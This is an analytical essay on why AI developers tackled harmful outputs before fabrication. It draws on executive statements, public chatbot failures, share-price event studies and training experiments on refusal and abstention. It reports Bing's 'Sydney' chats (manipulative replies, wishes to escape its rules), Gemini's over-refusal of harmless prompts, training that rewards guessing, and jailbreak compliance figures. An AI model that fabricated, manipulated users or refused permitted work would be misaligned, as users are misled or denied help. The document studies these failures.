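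Altman thus named truthfulness, not offensive text, as the main thing to fix. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders considered fabrication a minor problem. But a public warning also protects the company that gives it, because users who rely on the answers anyway have been warned. The Decoder suspected that the tweets were partly false modesty or clever "expectation management", but added that they were also true. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* reports that Altman later repeated the advice on OpenAI's podcast, telling users not to rely too heavily on ChatGPT because it hallucinates.

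### Google's fear for its reputation

Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out. At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would harm it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it was moving "more conservatively".

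Fabrication was part of this risk. Dean told employees that models "can make stuff up", and that a model that isn't sure might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He said that factual accuracy was really important for products like search, while bias, toxicity and safety were also paramount for other uses. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* ties Dean's phrase to "providing wrong information". The full CNBC text quotes the phrase without specifying which failures he meant, but Pichai's remark about trust makes most sense if they included wrong answers.

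In the model above, Google faced a much higher chance of blame for each fabrication than OpenAI did, because billions of people used its search engine to find facts, while ChatGPT had just passed one million users and came with a warning. Gizmodo (2022) drew a similar contrast between Google and smaller companies "with little to lose". Google's case therefore fits well with the broad commercial explanation, that companies pay attention to failures they expect to be blamed for, but not with the narrower claim that only harmful outputs brought such blame.

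Google's research was consistent with what its executives said. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, as an attempt to train dialogue that was factually grounded as well as safe. Google checked accuracy against outside information, which went beyond anything Anthropic did in its own paper. So at least one large developer had made factual grounding an explicit training goal before ChatGPT existed.

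The executives' account warrants some caution because they were talking to worried employees, and it is more flattering to be responsible than to be slow. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, since search advertising paid for the company. The Decoder argued that Google could not rush ahead as OpenAI had because it would have to reinvent part of its business. CNBC quoted a Morgan Stanley report that language models might take market share from search. These concerns could have delayed a chatbot whether or not it made things up.

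Fear of regulators is harder to find in the executives' own words. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, said at a conference in December 2022 that these technologies carry "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". The suggestion that regulators might otherwise step in came from Curry (2022), the journalist who reported Manyika's remarks in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

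### What changed once Google had a chatbot

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about two months after the meeting. Bard made a factual error in its own promotional video, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $100 billion in market value that day, according to Fortune (2023). Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google search, was by then warning publicly that hallucination could produce a "convincing but completely fictitious answer".

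In March Google's leaders faced their employees again. Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reports that many employees voted for a question about why Google would choose search, which is about finding true information, as the first big application for Bard and ChatGPT-style "language models, not knowledge models". Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard, replied, "Bard is not search." He called it a "creative companion" but conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search.

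A month earlier, Google had written that it would bring its latest AI advances into its products "starting with Search". Calling the same product a creative companion lowers the accuracy that users can reasonably expect, much as Altman's advice did. Both companies could avoid some blame this way without making their products more accurate.

Google also worked on the reliability of Bard's answers. After announcing Bard, Google's leaders asked all employees to spend a few hours testing it and rewriting wrong answers. Krawczyk told the meeting that Google would try to get better at telling users how confident the model was. A company concerned only with its reputation would not have needed to do either, though both also help to avoid embarrassment.

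In an April television interview quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai said that nobody had solved fabrication and that all models had the problem. Asked whether it could be solved, he said this was "a matter of intense debate" and that he thought the industry would make progress. Google had meanwhile added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search. Pichai's answer is the closest of these statements to the common explanation, in which companies treated fabrication as a technical limitation that would shrink with time. But he gave it four months after telling employees that Google's reputation depended on trustworthy answers, so the company evidently held both views at once.

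### Accounts from inside Google and in court

Some Google employees thought the company had stopped being cautious. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw screenshots of internal messages, and Techyes reproduces The Verge's summary of its report. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. One complained that Bard frequently gave dangerous advice on things like landing a plane or scuba diving. According to the report, an internal safety team said in a risk evaluation that the system was not ready for general use, and Google overruled it.

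If this is accurate, Google did worry about its reputation, but competition outweighed that worry. The messages also show that false outputs can't always be separated from harmful ones. Wrong advice on landing a plane may be politely worded, but the error could kill someone. Employees who complained about it were concerned with both accuracy and safety.

Google gave a different reason for its delay at the 2023 trial over whether it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The US Justice Department argued that Google had long had the talent and technology for AI search and had held back innovation by not releasing it. Google answered that it had waited out of concern for society. Fortune (2023) quotes testimony from Raghavan that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology to users, because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity".

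Google had therefore given its employees a largely reputational reason for the delay and the court a moral one. The two reasons are compatible, and Pichai had also told employees that Google needed to be "bold and responsible". But a defendant accused of protecting a monopoly has an obvious interest in describing its delay as responsible. On both occasions, Google's executives named false answers alongside toxic ones as a reason to wait. That shared explanation is more credible than either motive, because neither audience required it.

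Elias's article is also in the trial record as a government exhibit. It is a press report of a meeting rather than a private memo, so being an exhibit does not make it stronger evidence of motive.

### Where later documents place fabrication

Developers' later documents usually treat fabrication as a matter of honesty or answer quality, and only sometimes as a safety problem. Chalkidis's survey of alignment documents up to 2025 lists hallucination and fabrication under truthfulness, along with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It lists offensive content, crime, weapons and cyberattacks, among other things, under harmlessness. The survey's examples show that individual developers divided these categories differently.

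| Model | What the developer wrote | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Aimed for fewer hallucinations, and listed disinformation among its safety concerns | Honesty for the model's own errors, safety for deliberate misuse |
| Gemini 1 (Google) | Named factuality as an objective beside creativity and safety | A goal of its own |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Collected preferences on helpfulness and safety, and asked annotators to write truthful sample answers | Answer quality |
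| Llama 3 (Meta) | Wanted the model to "know what it knows" | Honesty |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | Aimed to minimise "model harms related to safety and hallucinations" | Harm |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | Gave annotators truthfulness and harmlessness as two of six criteria | Answer quality |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Mentioned reducing hallucinations as well as following its safety policies | A goal of its own |

Google came closest to treating fabrication as a safety problem. It counted hallucinations among the harms it wanted Gemma 2 to avoid, and its safety policies for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 covered medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Such a policy covers a false claim about a drug but not a wrong birthday. This fits the rival explanation based on severity, since a false statement is treated as a safety violation when it could injure somebody.

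The growth of the safety category is also consistent with developers prioritizing severe harms. Chalkidis found that developers added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to it, and later cyberattacks. Meta's list of critical risks for Llama 4 included both, along with child safety. Most of these dangers are grave, and a developer concerned only with publicity would have had less reason to concentrate on them. Developers also expanded the honesty category, adding sycophancy and deception.

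How a developer classifies fabrication matters most when two goals conflict. For some of Llama 2's training data, Meta told annotators to put harmlessness before "informativeness and helpfulness" whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Meta did not rank truthfulness in the instruction Chalkidis quotes. For Llama 3, Meta ran several experiments to find the mix of training examples that best balanced refusals against violations of its safety policies. It could manage that trade-off closely because it had a written policy and could therefore count violations.

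Developers can put factual errors in a separate category from disallowed content and still work on reducing them. For GPT-4, OpenAI added machine-written comparisons to its reward model's training data to target one kind of hallucination, in which a model adds claims that are missing from the text it has been given. This was a direct attempt to train fabrication out of the model at a time when, according to the common explanation, developers were waiting for better models to remove it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported tests for both factual errors and disallowed content, so readers could follow both problems whatever OpenAI called them.

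Developers' priorities have become harder to learn from such documents. Chalkidis graded the developers' openness on ten questions and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed a lot in their early projects and much less, or nothing, in later ones. Chalkidis attributes this mainly to a shift of attention towards reasoning and other new abilities, having nothing new to report about human feedback, and the growing use of machine-written training data, but does not rule out commercial secrecy. The reasons developers gave in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to the choices they made in 2025.

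### Silence about commercial motives

Researchers are expected to give technical reasons in technical papers, so the absence of commercial ones is very weak evidence against a business motive. For example, if researchers at a company that set its priorities for business reasons had a 5% chance of admitting this in a paper, and those at a company without such motives would never mention them, then finding no mention should lower a reader's estimate of the probability of a business motive from 50% to about 49%.

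The same caution applies to the technical reasons that developers did give, because a company benefits from saying that a fault is hard to fix and that every competitor has it too. Those reasons may still be correct, and OpenAI's three are specific enough for outsiders to test.

Chalkidis quotes a public warning about commercial pressure from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. Leike wrote in 2022 that technology companies were deciding "largely unilaterally" which values their models should follow, and that without a better process there was a risk of "these value questions being answered by commercial incentives". His warning about this future danger makes it more plausible that business considerations influenced what OpenAI trained. But he did not compare refusal with accuracy, so the warning does not show which of the two problems those considerations favoured.

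## Public chatbot failures and how the companies responded

Companies acted within days on most of the famous chatbot failures between 2016 and early 2026, whether the output was harmful or merely false. The two kinds of failure differed more in how they were noticed. A harmful output usually embarrassed the company as soon as somebody posted it, but a false one did so only after somebody checked it.

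The day counts in the table below start from the first widespread public complaint and are as exact as the dates allow. A fault is "visible" if a layperson could spot it in a screenshot without looking anything up.

| Case | Output | Visible? | Days until the company acted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft), March 2016 | Harmful: racist and sexist tweets | Yes | Under 1 | Withdrawal |
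| Galactica (Meta), November 2022 | False: invented papers and facts | Sometimes | 3 or fewer | Withdrawal of the public demo |
| Bard advertisement (Google), February 2023 | False: wrong claim about a telescope | No | Under 1 | Statement about testing |
| Bing demonstration (Microsoft), February 2023 | False: invented financial figures | No | 2 | Planned patch |
| Bing's "Sydney" chats (Microsoft), February 2023 | Harmful: hostile and manipulative replies | Yes | 1 after the best-known report | Restriction |
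| Gemini images (Google), February 2024 | Both: offensive and historically wrong | Yes | A few | Withdrawal of images of people, disclaimer |
| AI Overviews (Google), May 2024 | False: absurd advice in search results | Often | About 7 | Patch and restriction |
| Grok posts (xAI), July 2025 | Harmful: antisemitic posts | Yes | Under 1 | Deletion and restriction |
| Gemma (Google), November 2025 | False: invented allegation about a senator | No | A few | Withdrawal from one website |
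| Grok images (xAI), January 2026 | Harmful: sexualised images of real people | Yes | About 14 | Restriction, in steps |

### What the companies were willing to switch off

Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on a Wednesday. Users soon had it posting slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised by Friday. Lee wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft gave up little by withdrawing Tay, because it had built the chatbot for research on conversation.

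Meta and Google also withdrew models over fabrications. Scientists quickly found that Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, invented papers, sometimes under the names of real researchers. Meta closed the public demo within three days of launch. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that a model from Gemma, Google's family of open models for software developers, had made up an allegation of sexual misconduct about her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended Gemma to answer the public's factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through other routes.

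Companies have sometimes taken a model off the market because of fabrications. But Tay, Galactica and Gemma were all minor products. When a product that mattered to their business failed, the companies restricted or patched a feature and kept the rest running, whichever kind of failure it was.

xAI responded at different speeds to two failures of its chatbot, Grok. It had promoted Grok as less restrained than its rivals, yet when Grok praised Hitler on the social network X in July 2025, the company began deleting the posts and limited Grok's text replies the same day. Six months later, users were getting Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The images did more serious harm than the posts and were just as easy to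 recognise, so neither severity nor visibility explains why the response took about two weeks.

### Bing's wrong figures and Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft had both kinds of failure in one product within ten days. On February 7, 2023, it showed reporters a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, asked it for the "key takeaways" from the latest earnings report of the clothing company Gap. Bing replied with a list of financial figures, followed by a comparison with Lululemon, another clothing company (Fortune, 2023).

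Many of Bing's figures for Lululemon and Gap were wrong. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, checked them against the companies' reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, has a copy of his findings. Bing gave Lululemon's gross margin as 58.7%, a number that did not appear in the company's document, instead of 55.9%. It gave the operating margin as 20.7% instead of 19%, and earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. It also got Gap's cash and inventory wrong.

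Brereton published this on February 13, six days after the demonstration. CNBC's *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo* quotes what he wrote about the errors: "But no one noticed." He told CNBC that he hadn't been looking for errors at first either. Microsoft had made its claims about two listed companies in front of reporters, and anyone could have checked them against published accounts.

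Checking chatbots' answers was also unreliable, and even a careful critic could mistake a true statement for a fabrication. Brereton criticized Bing for faulting a handheld vacuum cleaner's short cord, saying the product had no cord. Willison, a software developer who repeated the criticism on his blog, later added an apology to Bing because a version with a 16-foot cord does exist.

Microsoft said it knew of Brereton's analysis and had studied it to improve the product, according to the California television station KEYT. Two days after Brereton's post, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of Bing's first week. For questions about things like numbers in financial reports, the company planned to send the model four times as much grounding data, the source text it bases answers on. It was also considering a control that would let users choose between precision and creativity.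 Users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but these ratings are hard to treat as evidence of accuracy because a user who doesn't check a wrong figure has no reason to mark it down.

Microsoft also wrote in the same review that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". The company thought it might need a tool for starting a new conversation. As of the evening of February 15, its plan for these chats was vaguer than its plan for the false figures.

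The next morning the New York Times published *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Kevin Roose's account of a two-hour conversation with Bing. Roose (2023) wrote that the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to be free of its rules, declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reports that the exchange made the newspaper's front page. NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that Bing compared another reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

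On February 17, a day after Roose's column, Microsoft limited Bing to five turns per chat and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* update explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the cap to the emotional and confused replies that researchers and journalists had drawn from the chatbot.

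Roose's column may have hastened Microsoft's cap on conversation length, but it didn't give Microsoft the idea. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose on Wednesday, before the column appeared, that the company might experiment with shorter conversations. GeekWire, a technology news site, also places Microsoft's review on Wednesday night, so the company was already working on the problem. This weakens the case that bad press determined the order of work. That case otherwise looks strong, because Microsoft described two faults in one post and, within 48 hours, restricted the product over the one the press had seized on.

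The cap also affected few users. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more. No comparable limit would have removed false figures, short of barring questions about numbers. Reducing them meant changing how the system supplied its model with evidence. The difference in speed is therefore at least as good evidence that harmful output was easier to control as that it was more embarrassing.

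Microsoft imposed the cap after a front-page scandal but began to loosen it within a week, after users who wanted longer chats objected on social media. The company raised the limits to six turns a chat and 60 a day and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By February 24 the daily limit was 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports.

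The Sydney incident was not really a failure of refusal. Bing declined when Roose asked for its internal code name, and when it began listing extreme fantasies, such as engineering a deadly virus, a filter seems to have deleted the message. Bing declared its love for Roose without being asked to, so there was no forbidden request to refuse. Microsoft was reacting to embarrassing output that a company could face even with excellent refusal training.

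Roose, an influential journalist, knew that chatbots make up facts, and a week earlier he had called Bing his favourite search engine. After the conversation, he wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models, even though the false earnings figures had come to light only three days before.

### What Alphabet's shares lost

Alphabet suffered its best-known loss over a false statement in a promotional video for Bard, in which someone asks what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. One of Bard's answers is that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such pictures in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Reuters pointed out the mistake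 on February 8, 2023, shortly before Google held an event about AI in search.

Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower that day, erasing more than $100 billion in market value. Bloomberg News (2023) notes that they had fallen only 2.8% after the company's disappointing earnings shortly before. The reaction surprised people who expected chatbot scandals to involve bigotry. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI didn't do a racism* found the error less troubling than Tay's tweets but still called it an "expensive wrong answer."

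A year later, Gemini, the Alphabet chatbot formerly called Bard, was producing pictures of historical figures with the wrong race and sometimes declined to show white people. The pictures spread widely in the week of February 19, 2024, and Google stopped Gemini from making images of people that Thursday, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports. Alphabet's shares fell over the images the following Monday.

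Estimates of that loss vary because they cover different periods. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* put it at more than $70 billion during Monday's trading, when the shares were down as much as 4.4%. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Faces ‘Clear and Present Danger’ of Falling Short in AI* (2024) gives $80 billion for a single day. Greek Reporter (2024) reports a 4.5% fall at the close and a loss of about $90 billion, but 4.5% of Alphabet's value of roughly $1.8 trillion is closer to $81 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* measures from the pause on Thursday and gives a fall of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion.

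Alphabet's share price fell by a larger percentage after its chatbot made one false statement than after a week of offensive images. This counts against the claim that harmful outputs cost developers more than fabrications, but investors had other reasons to sell both times.

At its Bard event, Google gave no details of how or when it would build the chatbot into search. Microsoft had announced a working product the day before, and its shares had risen 4.2% on the news. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Coulter and Bensinger, thought Google had fallen behind on AI in search and rushed its announcement. On this reading, the telescope error was a result of Google's position, and the loss in market value came from the prospect of a serious competitor in search.

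The Bing demonstration supports this reading. It contained more errors than the Bard advertisement, yet Microsoft's shares rose on the day. Investors did not know about the errors, so the rise is not evidence of how they would have judged them. It does show that investors can reward a demonstration full of false figures when nobody has checked it.

The 2024 fall in Alphabet's share price also had mixed causes. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned that Google might come to seem "an unreliable source for AI" and mentioned both its hallucinations and its bias. Bloomberg Law likewise attributes the fall to fear that Alphabet would fail at AI. If investors were judging Google's competence, they may have cared little whether the problem was a false statement or an offensive image.

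Google did not have to pay out either loss. A fall in the share price reflects what investors expect of future profits, though managers who own shares will certainly notice it. In the cost model, one case on the scale of Bard equals ten million fabrications at the invented cost of $10,000 each, so the average cost per case is a poor guide when a single case can be so extreme. A company afraid of another such case could check its advertisements more carefully, which is much cheaper than making the model reliable.

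### Event studies of AI failures

Economists try to separate the effect of an event from the general movement of the market. In an event study, they estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. Setting α to zero and β to one gives a rough estimate for the Gemini case. Fox Business reported that Alphabet fell 5.4% while the Nasdaq index fell 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −4.8%, a loss of about $86 billion. Market movements therefore explain only a small part of the total loss.

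The estimated loss depends on the comparison index, though. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one company can move the shares of others, and gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel lifting its rival AMD. If the index includes the rival, the rival's gain raises the index and makes the estimated loss too large. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell over Bard. If Microsoft made up a hypothetical fifth of the index, its gain would add 0.6 percentage points to Alphabet's apparent loss.

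*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value on average, and more recent failures lowered it more. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures, which is nearly the reverse of the order the common explanation predicts.

This study is the best available evidence against the idea that investors overlook inaccuracy, because it doesn't rely on two well-known days of trading in Alphabet shares. Its findings still may not apply to companies that build chatbots, because the sample covers AI services in general, where an accuracy failure could be a faulty fraud detector that directly loses the company customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during any of the incidents in the table, so no event study could include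 them.

Song and colleagues also found that small companies lost proportionally more than large ones. This seems to conflict with Jeff Dean's argument to Google's employees that a large company has more reputation at risk than a startup. Both could be true if startups escape scrutiny until they are big enough to have listed shares.

A much smaller study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), found an average short-term abnormal loss of 21% at five American banks and financial companies. That figure is hard to generalise from so few firms, and the study covers businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

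### Whether the fault was visible

One refinement of the common explanation is that companies responded to faults because they were visible, not because they were harmful. On this view, companies dealt with harmful outputs first only because most of them are obvious to anyone, while fabrications that needed checking went unpunished.

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. In May 2024, users shared screenshots of summaries that gave obviously false advice, such as putting glue on pizza. Google removed some of the summaries by hand and within about a week announced limits on when they would appear and which sources they could use. Google treated these obvious errors much as Microsoft had treated Tay's offensive tweets.

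The Bing demonstration supports the other half of it. The errors needed checking, and for six days they did Microsoft no harm.

Bard is the clearest counterexample. Few people could have said which telescope first photographed a distant planet, so most would not have noticed the error, but it cost more than any earlier false statement by a chatbot. Galactica and Gemma are also counterexamples, because invented papers and accusations look much like real ones.

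In each of these three cases, the claim was easy to check for someone with a large audience. Reuters checked Bard's statement on the day of a Google event. Scientists tested Galactica on their own fields, where they knew which papers existed. Blackburn could judge a story about herself better than anyone, and Google has good reason to answer a senator's letter. A fabrication that most readers would miss can therefore still harm a company if it reaches someone who knows the subject and can publicize the error, but most fabrications reach users who asked because they did not know the answer.

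Once someone has checked a chatbot's answer and found a factual error, the error is as easy to publicise as an obvious fault such as a slur. "The telescope did not take the first picture" fits in a headline just as well. Because the error is hard to see without checking, the company mainly gains time before it is noticed, and a chance that nobody will ever check.

The table has no example of a harmful output that needs expert checking, such as medical instructions with a subtly dangerous step. A company's response to such a case would help distinguish concern about severity from concern about publicity. Google employees' complaints about Bard's scuba diving advice come close, but they appeared in internal messages.

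Visibility doesn't explain the form of the response either. Google could turn off images of people and leave the rest of Gemini running, and Microsoft could shorten Bing's chats, but neither chatbot had a separate part that produced falsehoods and could be turned off. After the Bard advertisement, a Google spokesperson pointed to a testing programme starting that week, and the company later asked employees to rewrite wrong answers. By the test set out earlier, this favours the incentive explanation, because a fabrication that brought blame prompted real effort. But Google still released Bard to the public the month after the advertisement, without having solved its tendency to make things up, which is what one would expect if the problem was also difficult.

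### "Hallucination" as an excuse

In a blog post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google traced the images to two mistakes of its own. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Training against one kind of offence had therefore produced another, along with over-refusal and inaccurate pictures.

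Later in the post, though, Google says that hallucinations are "a known challenge" with all language models and that Gemini will make mistakes. That is true, but Google had just explained that this particular fault came from its tuning. Scott had similarly told Roose, when discussing Sydney, that teasing a model "down a hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality. Both companies described outputs that people had found offensive or disturbing as if they were examples of a technical limitation shared across the industry.

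Three months later, Google made the opposite argument about AI Overviews. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote that they generally don't hallucinate in the way other models might, and that errors came from things like misreading the nuances of language on the web. CMC Markets' *Will Google's AI Overview Rocky Rollout Affect Alphabet’s Share Price?* points out that the summaries were giving people false information whatever the cause. Reid's distinction was technically fair, since a model that repeats a joke from a web forum hasn't invented it. It also mattered to Google's business, because Raghavan's post had advised users to rely on Google Search for reliable information, and Google could hardly then describe hallucination as an ordinary feature of search results.

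These statements suggest that the companies used the word "hallucination" partly to manage blame, but they don't show that the companies chose their research priorities for the same reason.

### The failures that nobody noticed

These cases are all famous, so comparing them can give a badly wrong picture of how companies treat ordinary ones. Suppose a chatbot produces 10 harmful outputs and 1,000 fabrications. The public notices five of the harmful outputs and one fabrication, and the company responds to all six and no others. A table of known incidents would show that the company responded every time, though it had dealt with only half of the harmful outputs and one in a thousand fabrications. The real imbalance could be larger.

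The cases in the table therefore provide some evidence about what happens after the public notices a failure, but very little about how likely the public is to notice one. Six days passed before anyone publicly corrected Bing's figures, and that delay is more informative about the likelihood of notice than any of the responses. If invented numbers can go uncorrected for that long after a press launch event, with the correct ones freely available, a wrong answer in a private chat will rarely reach anyone but the user.

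Counting incidents by type would not solve the problem, because the count would mostly reflect what journalists and contributors found worth reporting. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions and files press coverage, including Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology for Tay. A count would also miss faults that companies found and fixed before release, and companies may have done this more often for harmful outputs, which they had filters and written policies to catch.

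## Theory and training experiments on which problem is harder

A few hundred examples are enough to train a language model to refuse plainly harmful requests, though it will then refuse many harmless ones too. No comparable shortcut exists for factual accuracy, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact that it never learned. Abstention is of intermediate difficulty, since developers can easily train a crude version, but the model then declines many questions it would have answered correctly. The main alternative to the commercial explanation is that refusal came first because it was easier. This explains well why accuracy came later, but explains less well why abstention did.

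### How developers train refusal

To train refusal, a developer collects harmful requests and writes a refusal for each. The developer adds ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training then adjusts the model to make these replies more probable. RLHF can follow, with raters preferring refusals to harmful answers.

Graders can do nearly all of this work from the text alone. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Whether a request deserves a refusal is usually clear from its wording, despite the hard cases OpenAI's contractors met, and doesn't depend on which model receives it. A developer can therefore reuse the same examples for any number of models.

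Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four small open models from four developers on one set of 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. They varied what the safety examples said, then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sounded harmful. The results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of each kind were as follows.

| Reply used in the safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
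|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then a reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

With the usual examples, which give a refusal followed by a reason, the model stopped helping with almost all harmful requests but also declined about 60% of harmless ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. When the examples kept the explanation but dropped the stock refusal, the model answered many of those harmless requests but was slightly less safe. The other models showed the same trend.

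This ease was public knowledge by 2023, when *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reported that a few hundred safety examples made open models considerably safer without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. It also reported that too many such examples led to "exaggerated safety".

Such training is shallow, though. On four tests that included jailbreaks and other difficult requests, Kim and Kim's Llama model still complied 21% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that models can refuse a request even when their internal activity marks it as harmless, which suggests that refusal is partly an automatic response to certain words. It is easy to train a model to refuse blunt requests, but still difficult to train it to refuse only the requests it should when determined users pressure it.

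### How developers train abstention

Before training a model to abstain, a developer has to find out which questions it can answer correctly. The developer asks it questions with known answers and marks its replies. The training examples keep the answer where the model was right and replace it with "I don't know" where it was wrong. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several projects that built their data this way and warns that the resulting models can abstain too much or keep fabricating answers.

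This method is harder than training refusal. Someone has to supply the correct answers, because a grader can't get them by reading the reply. The examples also fit only the model that produced them, much like the human demonstrations that OpenAI found misleading. Many questions fall between the two labels, as when a model names the right river in three attempts out of ten.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring replies as the model produces them. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and trains it toward the replies that score above the group's average. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question four times, once correctly, once with "I don't know" and twice wrongly. Under the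 usual reward the average is 0.25, so GRPO discourages "I don't know" as much as the wrong answers. Under TruthRL's reward the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" scores above it and is reinforced.

| Reply | Usual reward | Relative to average | TruthRL reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong (each of two) | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

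The usual training reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Since a made-up answer has some chance of being right, the model learns to guess. *KARL* (2026) observed this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the usual reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

The three-level reward also has a fault, because on hard questions many groups of replies contain no right answer, which makes "I don't know" the best reply in those groups. In the *KARL* experiments, this pushed models into an "abstention trap", in which they learned to abstain before finding answers they were capable of giving.

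Developers can move between these extremes by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and fabrication. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) states the reward in the prompt, at values from 0.2 to 0.8, so that one model can learn to be more or less cautious on request.

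Training takes little computing power, at least for small models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters for 100 steps in about 20 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip. Getting right answers is the greater expense.

### How many right answers abstention costs

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions that they had to answer from retrieved documents and their own memory. Some of the questions had no available answer. Trust-Align 3B, the smaller of two models from a series trained to abstain, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and the share it got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

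These percentages imply about 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones. The training therefore gained about 160 correct abstentions and lost about 185 right answers. The refusals were also poorly targeted, since they should have fallen mainly on questions the model used to get wrong. Before the training, the model had correctly answered 43% of the questions it now declined, not far below the 50% for those it still attempted. The larger Trust-Align model had almost the same problem, with right answers falling from 57.9% to 24.5%.

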